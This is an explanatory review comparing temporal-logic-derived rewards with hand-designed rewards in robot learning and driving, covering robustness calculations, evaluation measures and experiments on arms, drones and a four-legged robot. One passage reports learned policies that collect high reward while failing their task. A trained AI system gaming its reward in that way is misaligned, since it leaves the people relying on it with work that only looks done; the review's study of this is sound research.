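# Temporal-logic rewards against hand-designed rewards in robot learning and driving: the experimental record

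## What is a logic-derived reward, and what is it compared with?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The learner, which may be a robot arm, a drone or a simulated car, repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting position until success, failure or a time limit, and a trajectory is the record of states and actions in that episode. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, though most algorithms count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

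Engineers usually write the reward by hand, as a formula that combines distances, bonuses and penalties. Papers call such a hand-designed reward "shaped", "dense", "heuristic" or "vanilla". For a logic-derived reward, engineers instead state the task as a requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold at certain times, and a program computes the reward from that requirement. Researchers have compared the two kinds of reward on robot arms, quadrotors (drones with four rotors), walking robots, racing cars and simulated road traffic.

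### Hand-designed rewards and their coefficients

In *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh used a typical hand-designed reward as their quadrotor baseline. At every step it subtracts 0.004 times the distance to the goal, 0.0002 times the orientation angle, 0.0003 times the rate of rotation and 0.0005 times the speed. They took the formula from earlier work and thought its coefficients hinted at extensive experimentation.

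Coefficients like these set the trade-off between objectives, such as how much risk to accept for more speed. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that most published driving rewards add terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, while others weight the terms by hand. They found no intuitive guideline for choosing the weights. Designers rely on trial and error instead. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) corresponded with driving researchers, and eight teams described how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a linear formula and then adjusted its weights or terms until the car drove acceptably.

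The resulting trade-offs can favor unsafe driving. Knox and colleagues compared two imaginary trips, one where the car drives well but crashes halfway and one where it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions they could check gave the trip with the crash a higher return. They then calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked earned the higher return. For all nine functions, that crash rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17, although one function came from a racing game, where the comparison hardly applies.

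Even experienced practitioners adjust reward weights many times and can still end up with poor ones. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must touch down between two flags. Five saw only the returns their weights gave to pairs of example flights. They changed the weights about 50 times on average, and landers trained on their final rewards reached the pad in 20% of attempts. The other six also saw a score for how well their reward's ranking of the flights agreed with an expert's. They made about 44 changes on average, and their landers succeeded 63% of the time. The groups are small and the standard errors are close to 20 percentage points, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

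*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write and revise reward code. It reports that most of the resulting rewards are still weighted sums, and that later rounds of revision mainly adjust the coefficients.

### Signal Temporal Logic and robustness

Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a language for stating requirements on quantities that vary over time, such as distance or speed. Its smallest unit is the predicate, an inequality about the current state, such as "distance to the goal below 0.2". Predicates can be combined with "and", "or" and "not", and temporal operators specify when a condition must hold. "Always" means at every moment of an interval, and "eventually" means at least one moment in it, so the end of the interval can set a deadline. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh required their quadrotor to come within 5 centimetres of its goal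 within five seconds, while always keeping its rate of rotation within 5 degrees per second.

In ordinary logic, a formula is either true or false of a trajectory. Early in training, nearly every trajectory makes the formula false, so a true-or-false result gives a learning algorithm little information. Robustness replaces that result with a number. The idea comes from Fainekos and Pappas's *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* and Donzé and Maler's *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010).

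The calculation starts with the predicates and works outwards. The robustness of a predicate is its margin, so "distance below 0.2" scores 0.2 minus the distance, which is −0.3 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.1 at a distance of 0.1. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the minimum of its parts, because all of them must hold, and "always" takes the minimum over time. "Or" takes the maximum of its parts, and "eventually" takes the maximum over time. The result is one number for the whole formula, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it.

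### A worked example

*Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) gives a simulated arm the task of reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles. A simplified version of this task shows how the two kinds of reward differ. It has one obstacle, a goal of radius 0.2, and trajectories of three steps. The requirement is "eventually at the goal, and always clear of the obstacle". Clearance is the distance to the obstacle's edge, and is negative inside the obstacle.

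| Step | A: distance to goal | A: clearance | B: distance to goal | B: clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 |

A and B both reach the goal, but B passes through the obstacle. The goal margins for A are −0.3, −0.1 and 0.1, and "eventually" takes the largest, 0.1. A's smallest clearance from the obstacle is 0.05. "And" takes the lower of these two values, so A's robustness is 0.05. B has a higher goal value, 0.15, but its smallest clearance is −0.05, so its robustness is −0.05.

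A hand-designed reward might instead equal, at each step, the negative distance to the goal plus c times the clearance. With c = 1, the return is −0.35 for A and −0.20 for B, so B, the trajectory with the collision, scores higher. With c = 3, the returns are 0.75 for A and 0.50 for B, so A scores higher. The returns are equal at c = 1.75, and nothing in the task statement indicates that value.

Raising c also doesn't always fix the ranking. If B finished with a clearance of 0.6 instead of 0.3, its clearances would sum to more than A's. Its distances already sum to less, so B would score higher for every positive c. In a sum, large clearances at some steps can offset a collision at another. A sensible engineer would add a separate penalty for contact, and with c = 1 and the original numbers, any penalty above 0.15 would rank A first, but the engineer would have to choose the size of that penalty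 too.

Robustness also has two drawbacks. First, if A had ended right at the centre of the goal, its score would still be 0.05, because the narrow pass at step 2 sets the minimum. Researchers call this effect masking. Second, standard algorithms assume that the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property), but at step 3, B is at the goal and well clear of the obstacle, and its position doesn't show that it collided one step earlier.

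Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, treat this dependence on history as the central obstacle to using robustness as a reward. Li and colleagues accepted the dependence and gave the robustness as a reward once, at the end of the episode. Their reward is called the TLTL reward after Truncated Linear Temporal Logic, a logic related to STL that does not require time limits. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh instead computed robustness over a short window of the trajectory, which gives earlier feedback but ignores everything outside the window. Other researchers add recent states to what the learner observes, an approach that becomes more demanding as the formula's time span grows. Bozkurt and colleagues add a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks which stage of the task the learner has reached.

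### The search for a fair yardstick

Policies trained on different rewards can't be compared by their returns, because each reward has its own scale. Multiplying a reward by ten makes every return ten times larger without changing the ranking of policies. In the example above, A earns 0.75 under one reward and 0.05 under the other for the same movements. Li and colleagues called comparing returns on different scales "meaningless". Balakrishnan and Deshmukh normalised both of their quadrotor curves to a common range, which lets them fit on one plot. But each normalised curve still measures progress on its own reward, so two policies at 0.9 may behave quite differently.

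A policy can even earn a high return while failing the task. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined rewards that two automated methods, Eureka and URDP, had produced for 20 tasks with dexterous robot hands. With 10.4% of Eureka's rewards and 4.7% of URDP's, the learner collected high reward but failed the task. Experimenters therefore need a measure that is independent of the two rewards they are comparing, and they have used three.

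One way to compare the policies is by the robustness of the task formula. Li and colleagues took the trajectories learned under the hand-designed rewards and rescored them with the formula. Robustness has a fixed zero, which marks the border between success and failure. But only the policy with the logic-derived reward was trained on this quantity, so the comparison favours that policy. Bozkurt and colleagues also point out that a policy can have high expected robustness because of a few excellent trajectories, even if it often breaks the requirement. For example, nine episodes at −0.05 and one at 1.0 have a positive average of 0.055, although 90% of them violate the requirement. They therefore report the satisfaction rate, the share of episodes that meet the formula, alongside robustness.

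A separate ranking score is another option. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *HPRS*, sort requirements into safety, target and comfort, and score an episode as

F = S + ½T + ¼C.

Here S is 1 if the episode breaks no safety requirement and 0 otherwise, T is 1 if it reaches the target and 0 otherwise, and C is the average share of time steps at which the comfort requirements hold. A score of at least 1.0 means the episode was safe, and a score of at least 1.5 means it was safe and reached the target. An episode with a crash cannot score above 0.75, so a parked car always scores higher than one that crashes. Knox and colleagues found the reverse in most driving rewards.

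These thresholds are exact only for a single episode. If half the episodes score 1.75 and the other half score 1.25 because they stay safe and comfortable but never arrive, the mean is 1.5 and half the attempts have failed. Success rates for each class of requirement avoid this ambiguity, and *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) reports them next to the curves.

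Berducci and colleagues stress in their 2021 paper that no policy was trained on the score F. But F has the same three classes in the same order as their logic-derived reward, HPRS (hierarchical potential-based reward shaping), so a hand-designed reward that strikes a different balance loses points. There is also a bias in the other direction. They tuned the settings for soft actor-critic, one of their two learning algorithms, under each environment's original reward, which may have helped the hand-designed rewards. Knox and colleagues describe a related problem, that a reward tuned by trial and error suits the algorithm its designer was using at the time, so later comparisons between algorithms favour that one.

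The remaining way to compare the two rewards is to use the benchmark's own success test. Muslimani and colleagues, for example, counted a landing as successful if at least one leg of the craft touched down on the pad. Such a test is easy to understand and comes from neither reward. It can still favour the hand-designed reward, because the designer may have adjusted the weights until the test results were good, and because the test does not measure comfort or safety margins that are included only in the formula. If the engineer copies the success condition into the formula, the test favours the logic-derived reward instead.

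Some benchmark scores also poorly reflect what people would call success. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the authors watched recordings of trained policies and rated how fully each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark score on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks (0.78), but only weakly on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoids (0.26). Rating errors may partly explain the weak correlation, since forward speed is hard to judge from video of a strange gait.

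Once the measure of performance is chosen, the experiments still need to be compared on learning speed, variation between training runs, constraint violations and unintended behaviour. Learning speed is the amount of practice a policy needs to reach a given score. Chance strongly affects training, so it matters whether a curve averages 4 independent runs, as in Li and colleagues' simulations, or 10, as in Berducci and colleagues' 2021 experiments. Constraint violations should be counted separately, because a policy can finish more tasks and also hit more obstacles. Unintended behaviour is harder to count. It includes anything that earns reward in a way the engineer did not foresee, and a score built on the same assumptions as the reward may miss it.

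The last is the hand tuning that remains. A formula has no visible weights, but somebody chose the radius of 0.2 and the units. If the clearances in the worked example were in centimetres and the goal distances in metres, the robustness of A would change from 0.05 to 0.1 and that of B from −0.05 to −5. The signs, and therefore the verdicts, would stay the same, but the learner trains on the sizes, which would change. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh warn that variables on different scales contribute unequally to robustness and can make training erratic.

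## Do robot arms learn better from logic-derived rewards?

In the few experiments that trained robot arms on both kinds of reward, the logic-derived reward roughly matched the best hand-designed one on simple reaching and usually beat it on tasks with several stages. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the experiments differ in how good the hand-designed reward was and how they scored the policies, and one used a different learning algorithm for each reward. The inventors of the logic-derived rewards also ran all of these comparisons.

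### One goal, then three in order

Li and colleagues ran the earliest comparison on a simulated three-joint arm that moves in a plane. The arm observes its joint angles, joint velocities and tip position. It sets the joint velocities, and the simulator adds random noise to them. In the easier of two tasks, the tip must reach a goal while avoiding two obstacles.

They wrote two hand-designed rewards for this task. The discrete reward pays 5 within 0.2 of the goal, −2 inside an obstacle and 0 everywhere else. The distance reward is

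r = −c₁d + c₂(o₁ + o₂),

where d is the distance from the tip to the goal and o₁ and o₂ are the distances to the two obstacles. The TLTL reward is the robustness of the formula "eventually always within 0.2 of the goal, and always outside both obstacles". "Eventually always" means that the arm must arrive and then stay until the episode ends.

In the harder task, the arm has to visit a red, a green and a blue goal in that order while avoiding three obstacles. The discrete reward gives 5 for visiting the goals in the right order and −5 for visiting them in the wrong order or failing to avoid an obstacle. The distance reward uses three coefficients to encourage the tip to move towards the next goal and away from the other two goals and the obstacles. Li and colleagues had to add a record of the goals already visited to determine which one came next. The TLTL formula expresses the order directly.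 It requires the arm to visit red, then green, then blue, to stay out of green and blue until it has visited red, to stay out of blue until it has visited green, never to return to a goal, and always to avoid the obstacles.

The learning algorithm was relative entropy policy search (REPS). In each iteration, the arm performs a batch of episodes with slightly different commands. The algorithm weights each episode exponentially by its return, then moves the policy towards the weighted average of the commands. It needs only the total return from each episode, which suits a reward given at the end. The policy has separate parameters for every time step, so the arm can learn to go to red early and to blue late without observing where it has already been.

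Training lasted 200 iterations for one goal and 500 for three. The paper gives both 20 and 30 as the number of episodes per iteration, so training took at least 4,000 episodes for one goal and 10,000 for three. Li and colleagues repeated each comparison with 4 random seeds. For the distance reward, they searched a grid of coefficients and reported the best result. They also tested both hand-designed rewards with a version of REPS that uses feedback from every step, but it learned only slightly faster.

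With one goal, the well-tuned distance reward did about as well as the TLTL reward, which had no coefficients to tune. The TLTL reward did considerably better with three goals. The discrete reward produced no useful policy on the harder task because the arm received the bonus too rarely to learn from it.

The margin is partly due to weak comparison rewards. The distance reward increases without limit as the arm moves away from obstacles. When the arm stretches away from everything, all distances grow at about the same rate, so with one goal the reward rises whenever 2c₂ is greater than c₁. With three goals, one distance term rewards moving the tip inwards and five reward moving it outwards. A more usual design would combine a reward for approaching the next goal, a bonus for each goal reached in order and a fixed penalty for contact. Li and colleagues tested distance-based and fixed rewards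 only separately, so their experiment doesn't show how the TLTL reward would compare with a combination of the two.

### Scoring every policy by the formula

Li and colleagues scored every policy by TLTL robustness, even though this favors the policy trained on it. They chose it because a robustness above zero always means success, while the meaning of a discrete or distance reward depends on the values and coefficients the designer chose.

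However, the learning curves show average robustness, and the paper gives no success rate for the simulated tasks, so the share of episodes that satisfied the formula is unknown. A negative robustness score also doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. An arm that visits all three goals in order but cuts 0.3 deep into an obstacle scores −0.3, as does an arm that avoids every obstacle but never comes closer than 0.5 to the last goal, if nothing else in its trajectory is worse.

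The formula for three goals is also stricter than its English description. The ban on returning to a goal applies from the next time step, so an arm that spends two consecutive steps inside the same goal violates it. An engineer would probably not count that as a failure. A policy trained on another reward can lose robustness for such violations, which the policy trained on the formula has learned to avoid.

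### Placing toast with a real arm

The same authors also compared the rewards on a physical robot, where the result rests on more than robustness. Baxter, a robot with a seven-joint arm, had to learn how to put a piece of bread into a toaster and when to open its gripper. The formula required it never to hit the table or the toaster, to reach the slot eventually, and to keep the gripper closed until then and open afterwards.

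The hand-designed reward was

r = −c₁s + c₂t − c₃g,

where s is the distance to the slot, t is the distance to the toaster and g is the error in the gripper's position, from 0 to 100. Until the hand has come within 3 centimetres of the slot's centre, the correct position is fully closed. After that, it is fully open. Li and colleagues tuned the three coefficients by hand and reported the best outcome, since an exhaustive search on a physical robot was not feasible.

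Each training run had 80 iterations of 10 episodes. Episodes lasted about six seconds, so a run took roughly 80 minutes of movement. The researchers removed the toaster during training and lowered the robustness whenever the hand entered the space where the toaster would have stood, so the robot could make mistakes without damaging anything.

The TLTL policy succeeded in all ten of its trials. The policy from the hand-designed reward, also run ten times, failed to learn the task because it never learned when to open the gripper. The gap is large, but the paper reports no repeated training runs on Baxter, so luck in training may have affected either result.

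Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two rewards combine their parts. In the weighted sum, a large c₁ makes the robot concentrate on reaching the slot and neglect the gripper. Robustness depends only on the worst part. If the margins are 0.3 for clearance, −0.1 for reaching the slot and −0.4 for the gripper, the score is −0.4, and only better use of the gripper can raise it. Masking helps here because it directs learning to the least satisfied part. This works only if the margins have comparable scales, so the researchers normalised them by hand. Berducci and colleagues later retested the TLTL reward on tasks with many more requirements, where it did much worse.

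The hand-designed formula also has a problem that the paper does not discuss. When the hand comes within 3 centimetres of the slot with its gripper closed, g jumps from 0 to 100 and stays there until the gripper starts to open. Leaving the toaster term aside, moving from the 3-centimetre boundary to the centre adds at most 0.03c₁ to the reward per step, while the closed gripper subtracts 100c₃. If c₃ is large, a robot that has not yet learned to open its gripper gets more reward by staying outside the boundary. A c₃ small enough to make crossing worthwhile would also make the penalty for a completely wrong gripper position smaller than the penalty for being 3 centimetres away, so the robot would have little reason to correct its gripper. A bonus for releasing the bread in the slot might have helped, but the baseline did not include one.

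### Formulas without a hand-designed rival

Some related experiments show that an arm can succeed with a logic formula, but they don't show whether a hand-designed reward would have done worse. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020) used STL for planning. They trained a neural network on random movements in a simulator to predict the next state. At every step, the controller uses this network to predict the results of many short action sequences and calculates the robustness of each predicted trajectory. An evolutionary search improves the sequences, the robot carries out the first action of the best one, and the search starts again from the new state. The method uses robustness to rank plans, not as a reward for training a policy.

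In the experiment, a simulated Fetch arm only has to reach a point, although the paper's abstract mentions a pick-and-place arm. The hand must come within 0.1 of the goal along each of three axes. The arm succeeded every time, with an average robustness of 0.067 over 30 runs. The highest possible robustness is 0.1, so at its closest the hand was, on average, about 0.033 from the goal along the axis with the largest error.

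Kapoor and colleagues also tested adaptive cruise control. A simulated car follows another car that speeds up and slows down erratically, and the controller sets only the follower's acceleration. The formula requires the gap to eventually stay between 15 and 50 for the rest of the episode. A constant gap of 32.5 would give the highest possible robustness, 17.5. Average robustness over 30 runs was 7.7, with a standard deviation of 5.5, and the researchers describe the values as consistently positive. But the formula restricts only the last part of a trajectory, so a car could come dangerously close early in the episode and still satisfy it.

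They did not train a controller on a hand-designed reward for either the arm or the car. On two simpler problems, they did score the finished controllers with the benchmark's original reward, the reverse of Li and colleagues' scoring method. A controller that balanced a pole on a cart consistently earned the maximum of 200. Another, which drove an underpowered car out of a valley, averaged 89.1, slightly below the 90 that counts as solving the problem. Planning with a formula can therefore also produce a high hand-designed reward, at least on easy problems. These scores can't show whether the formula or the hand-designed reward would have led to better control.

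Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, moved from the arm to a simulated vehicle that had to reach either one goal or three goals in order. They compared their new algorithm with REPS but gave both a logic-derived reward, so the results don't show which kind of reward is better. They wrote that they left out hand-designed rewards because the earlier work had shown that REPS with robustness did better.

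*ARM-FM* (2025) uses foundation models to write reward machines and tests them on five Meta-World arm tasks, such as putting a puck on a shelf. It replaces the benchmark's dense reward with a sparse one, then compares learning from the sparse reward alone with learning from the sparse reward plus the reward machine. This measures how much the reward machine helps when the robot has very little other guidance, which is a much easier test than a comparison with the dense reward.

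### Formulas written from a video

A more demanding test came in September 2026. Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *Video2STL*, compared logic-derived rewards with the dense rewards supplied with *ManiSkill3* (2024), a simulator and benchmark for robot learning. Their formulas come from a video of a person doing the task once, in four steps:

1. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, lists the events in the video and their order. It has to use a fixed vocabulary with terms such as "near", "grasped", "released", "at goal" and "static".
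2. The model turns the list into a set of STL formulas, leaving every distance and time limit blank.
3. A program fills in the blanks from successful trajectories of the robot.
4. The program tests each formula on other successful trajectories and discards it if more than about a tenth of them violate it.

In PushCube, the robot has to push a cube to a goal area. One formula requires the cube to eventually move towards the goal, be there soon afterwards, and lie still soon after that.

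The reward has two parts. The first gives feedback at every step, based on short formulas. A program calculates each formula's robustness over the recent past, rescales it to lie between −1 and 1, and averages the results. The second rewards progress through a long formula, which the program divides into K stages. The robot receives 1/K the first time it reaches each stage in the right order and on time. It receives this reward only once per stage, so it can't gain more by dropping an object and picking it up again.

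This design avoids two weaknesses of a single score at the end of the episode. The benchmark's standard settings multiply a reward's value by 0.8 for every step of delay, so a reward 50 steps away keeps only about 1/70,000 of its value, and an end-of-episode score would hardly influence the robot's early actions. Averaging the short formulas also limits masking, but it lets good scores on some formulas offset a violation of another, as in a hand-designed sum.

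The third method in the comparison was reward code written by a language model. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of the task and of the objects in the simulator, and it wrote a dense reward as a program, the same form as a hand-designed reward. On 13 of 17 arm tasks, policies trained on this code matched or outperformed policies trained on experts' rewards, with five seeds per task. For StackCube, in which the robot puts one cube on another, GPT-4 needed human feedback to write a reward that worked reliably. Atasever and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.6 for their comparison.

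They trained all the policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, and changed only the reward. Training lasted 2 million steps for PushCube, 30 million for StackCube and 10 million for PlaceSphere, in which the robot puts a ball into a container. Each cell below shows the percentage of episodes in which the robot succeeded at some point, followed by the percentage in which it was still successful at the end.

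| Task | Video2STL | Benchmark's dense reward | Text2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushCube | 95 / 93 | about 100 / 84 | about 65 / 23 |
| StackCube | 98 / 95 | 73 / 52 | 98 / 96 |
| PlaceSphere | 91 / 75 | 55 / 55 | not solved |
| Average of all four tasks | 85.8 / 67.0 | 81.5 / 59.5 | 65.0 / 42.3 |

The approximate PushCube figures follow from the averages and the results on the other tasks, assuming that Text2Reward scored zero on PlaceSphere. The averages include a fourth task, LiftPegUpright, where the Video2STL policy did far worse than both alternatives because it often let go of the peg too early.

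Success is measured by the benchmark's own tests. According to *MOTIF* (2026), a study of skill transfer between robots, the cube must lie fully inside the target area in PushCube, the upper cube must be stable and the gripper open in StackCube, and the ball must rest stably in the container in PlaceSphere. These tests don't depend on the robustness of a formula. If they favour any of the rewards, it is probably the dense one, which comes from the same benchmark. The advantage on StackCube and PlaceSphere is therefore more convincing than a lead in robustness would be.

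Video2STL's thresholds came from successful robot trajectories, which gave it information the other rewards lacked. A team facing a new task would need another way to obtain such trajectories before using the method.

The result also depends on how success is measured. Video2STL beat the dense reward on two of the four tasks and lost on the other two when success at any moment counted, but it won on three when the robot still had to be successful at the end of the episode. On PushCube, the robot trained with the dense reward got the cube to the target in nearly every episode, but about one in six of those successes did not last.

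Atasever and colleagues write that their method gave a stronger learning signal than Text2Reward on three of the four tasks. Their figures show a clear advantage on only two, PushCube and PlaceSphere. The two methods practically tied on StackCube, and Text2Reward did better on LiftPegUpright.

They tested each policy on 128 episodes, so chance in testing is unlikely to explain a gap like 98% against 73%. But they do not state how many times they trained each policy, and the 4.3-point lead in the average rate of success at some point in an episode could easily come from variation between training runs. The gaps of 25 and 36 points on StackCube and PlaceSphere are harder to explain that way, although one unlucky training run can still ruin a result.

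### When the learning algorithm changes too

In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*, Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026) report more training runs, but they changed the algorithm as well as the reward. They trained a simulated Panda arm on two tasks. In Random Cue, a signal selects one of two regions. The arm must first keep out of that region, then enter it and stay there for half a second before a five-second deadline. In Ping-Pong, the arm must hit an incoming ball into a target zone within 2.5 seconds.

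STL-SVPG differentiates a smoothed version of robustness through the simulator to calculate how a small change in each action would have changed the score of the whole trajectory. In Ping-Pong, the formula requires only that the ball eventually enters the target. A stroke that misses still has a robustness value, and its derivative indicates how to adjust the stroke. The method also trains 64 policies together, which share improvements while a repelling term keeps them different.

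The comparison algorithms were PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD-MPC2, which learns to predict the effects of actions and uses those predictions to plan. They trained on dense rewards that the researchers had developed over several rounds with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. These functions rewarded progress, gave bonuses for completion and penalised unsafe behaviour. Zheng and colleagues used six seeds and 1,000 test episodes per seed, and counted an episode as successful if its exact robustness was positive. The table gives the average success rate in per cent and the standard deviation between seeds.

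| Algorithm | Reward | Random Cue | Ping-Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-SVPG, 64 policies | STL formula | 99.98 ± 0.04 | 35.78 ± 12.99 |
| STL-SVPG, 1 policy | STL formula | 93.22 ± 9.58 | 7.78 ± 10.46 |
| TD-MPC2 | dense | 96.72 ± 2.98 | 0.32 ± 0.38 |
| PPO | dense | 83.33 ± 40.82 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| SAC | dense | 25.00 ± 41.83 | 6.70 ± 9.23 |

On Random Cue, TD-MPC2 trained with the dense reward came close to the full method. PPO's figures are exactly what five perfect training runs and one complete failure would produce, so its main problem was reliability. On Ping-Pong, the full method succeeded more than five times as often as the best competing method. Scoring by the formula hardly biases this result, because the Ping-Pong formula only requires the ball to enter the target.

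Much of that lead depends on training many policies together. With a single policy, STL-SVPG succeeded in 7.78% of Ping-Pong episodes, about the same as SAC with its dense reward. But SAC had as many simulation steps as all 64 policies together, or 64 times as many as the single policy. The formula and the simulator's derivatives therefore seem to have made learning much more efficient, but it's unclear from the arm results how much each contributed. Zheng and colleagues ran their algorithm with a dense reward in place of the formula, but only on drone tasks.

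## Do quadrotors and walking robots learn better from logic-derived rewards?

The evidence from quadrotors is too limited to show which kind of reward works better. In one comparison, the logic-derived reward rose faster during training, but the researchers did not report how well the drone flew. The evidence from walking robots comes from one research group and one simulated robot. That robot learned to follow every speed used in training with the hand-designed reward and with most of the logic-derived ones. Some logic-derived rewards also worked at slightly higher speeds and gave the researchers control over the robot's gait, but most of the policies trained on them used more energy at low speed.

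### A reward for every step of a short window

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh designed the BHNR reward (bounded horizon nominal robustness) to give feedback sooner than the TLTL reward, which arrives only at the end of an episode. It suits requirements that begin with an "always" or "eventually" without a time limit, and the calculation has three steps:

1. Cut the trajectory into windows of a fixed length.
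2. Drop the outer "always" or "eventually". For each step in the window, calculate the robustness of the rest of the formula, using only the states from that step to the end of the window.
3. Use the result as the reward for that step.

Their quadrotor formula limits rotation and sets a five-second deadline for reaching the goal. The reward for each step is therefore the smaller of two margins: the rotation margin at that step, and 0.05 metres minus the drone's smallest distance to the goal between that step and the end of the window.

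Suppose the drone rotates so slowly that only its distance from the goal determines the reward, and that it flies from 1.0 to 0.8 metres away during one window. It is closest at the last step, so every step gets a reward of 0.05 − 0.8 = −0.75, which gives early actions credit for the progress that follows them. If the drone drifts from 0.8 to 1.0 metres instead, the closest remaining point is always the current one, so the reward falls from −0.75 to −0.95.

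The simulation ran at 200 steps per second, so the 100-step window lasted half a second. The deadline in the formula is ten times longer, so it had no effect on the reward. In this experiment BHNR was close to an ordinary distance reward, except that it depended on states up to half a second ahead and used the smaller of two margins, where an engineer would usually use their weighted sum.

### Faster learning, but of what?

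The policy commanded the four motors directly and had to fly the drone to a random goal. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh trained it with PPO for a million steps, using either the BHNR reward or the four-term reward that Hwangbo and colleagues published in 2017. They repeated the training with several random seeds but do not say how many. The BHNR learning curve rose faster and ended higher.

The rescaled curves show little about how well the drone flies, since each measures only its own reward. The paper reports neither the drone's final distance to the goal nor how often it broke the rotation limit. Rescaling can also make a poor policy look nearly perfect. If robustness starts at −100 and could rise to about 0, a policy that reaches −1 scores 0.99 on the rescaled axis, although it still violates the requirement and may be a metre from the goal.

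The training settings may also have favoured BHNR. Both policies used a discount factor of 0.95 per step, so a reward half a second away counted for only 0.6% of its value. The hand-designed reward describes only the current state, so with this discount the policy had little reason to plan more than about a tenth of a second ahead, whereas BHNR has some look-ahead built in. A discount factor closer to 1 might have narrowed the gap, but the experiment did not vary it.

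A million steps may also have been too few for either of the 2019 policies to finish learning. In *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026), policies that likewise set the motor speeds directly needed about 6 million steps of PPO before their reward levelled off, though in a different simulation.

In that work, the researchers also adjusted a hand-designed reward and the conditions for ending an episode to produce three quadrotor controllers with different settling times. Over 100 test trials, the controllers consistently met their targets for settling time, overshoot and remaining error. STL could express all these targets, but the researchers met them without an STL formula and did not train a controller with a logic-derived reward for comparison.

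### Logic as an examiner

Bernini, Bessa and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control*, used STL in a different way. They trained with a hand-designed reward and applied the formulas only afterwards, to score the finished controllers. Their task was to make a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a quadcopter weighing 28 grams, rotate at commanded rates. The reward was

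r = −min(1, ‖Ω* − Ω‖ / 3Ωₘₐₓ),

where Ω contains the current rates of rotation around the three axes, Ω* the commanded rates, and Ωₘₐₓ is the highest rate the drone should reach.

The formulas set three conditions for the half second after each new command. During the first quarter second, the drone must not overshoot the new rate by more than 10% of the change. During the next quarter second, it must stay within 5% of the change. At some point in the half second, it must come within 5% of the commanded rate.

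The best controller trained with SAC met these conditions in 96.6%, 99.5% and 97.4% of cases respectively. The researchers also tuned a PID controller for comparison. This is a conventional feedback controller that reacts to the current error, its sum over time and its rate of change. The PID controller never overshot, and it came close to the commanded rate in time in 70.5% of cases, but it settled within the 5% band in only 0.5%.

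A simple distance reward can produce a controller that satisfies temporal requirements that are not part of the reward, but Bernini and colleagues found only 9 controllers that complied with their specifications among about 5,000, and they needed the formulas to find them. They used the same formulas to select the best controllers and to score them, so the scores are probably slightly inflated. They left rewards derived from STL as their next step, so the study can't show whether such rewards would have produced good controllers more often.

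### A four-legged robot that follows speed commands

The experiments on legged locomotion do report behaviour. Atasever and colleagues tested Video2STL on robot arms and on a simulated Barkour, Google's four-legged robot. For Barkour, a vision-language model derived the formulas from a video of a dog running on a treadmill. They compared the resulting reward with the hand-designed one published with Barkour and with Text2Reward code written by GPT-5.6. Each policy trained for 400 million steps of PPO.

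The researchers then commanded nine forward speeds from 0.3 to 2.1 metres per second and ran 20 ten-second tests at each. A test counted as a success if the robot's average speed after the first second was within 15% of the command. The robot succeeded in every test with Text2Reward and with both versions of Video2STL, one using formulas from Qwen 3.8 and the other from GPT-5.6. With the hand-designed reward, it succeeded in every test up to 1.9 m/s, 5% of tests at 2.0 m/s and none at 2.1 m/s. It never fell under any of the four rewards.

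A slightly low top speed would be enough to cause the drop from 100% to 5%. To pass, the robot has to average at least 1.62 m/s when the command is 1.9 m/s, 1.70 when it is 2.0 and 1.79 when it is 2.1. A robot that ran at a little under 1.7 m/s whenever commanded to go faster would pass at 1.9 and fail almost every test above that.

The hand-designed reward's two failures also probably occurred at speeds outside the training range. The Video2STL paper does not state that range, but in *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026), every learned policy trained on commands up to 1.9 m/s. That paper reports exactly the same success rates and energy figures as the Video2STL paper for the hand-designed reward and for one version of Text2Reward, although it attributes the code to GPT-5.5. The two papers therefore probably report the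 same baseline policies, trained on the same range of speeds.

Energy use, measured as cost of transport, differed over the whole range. Cost of transport is the energy used divided by the product of the robot's weight and the distance covered. At a value of 1, moving the robot one metre takes as much energy as lifting it one metre.

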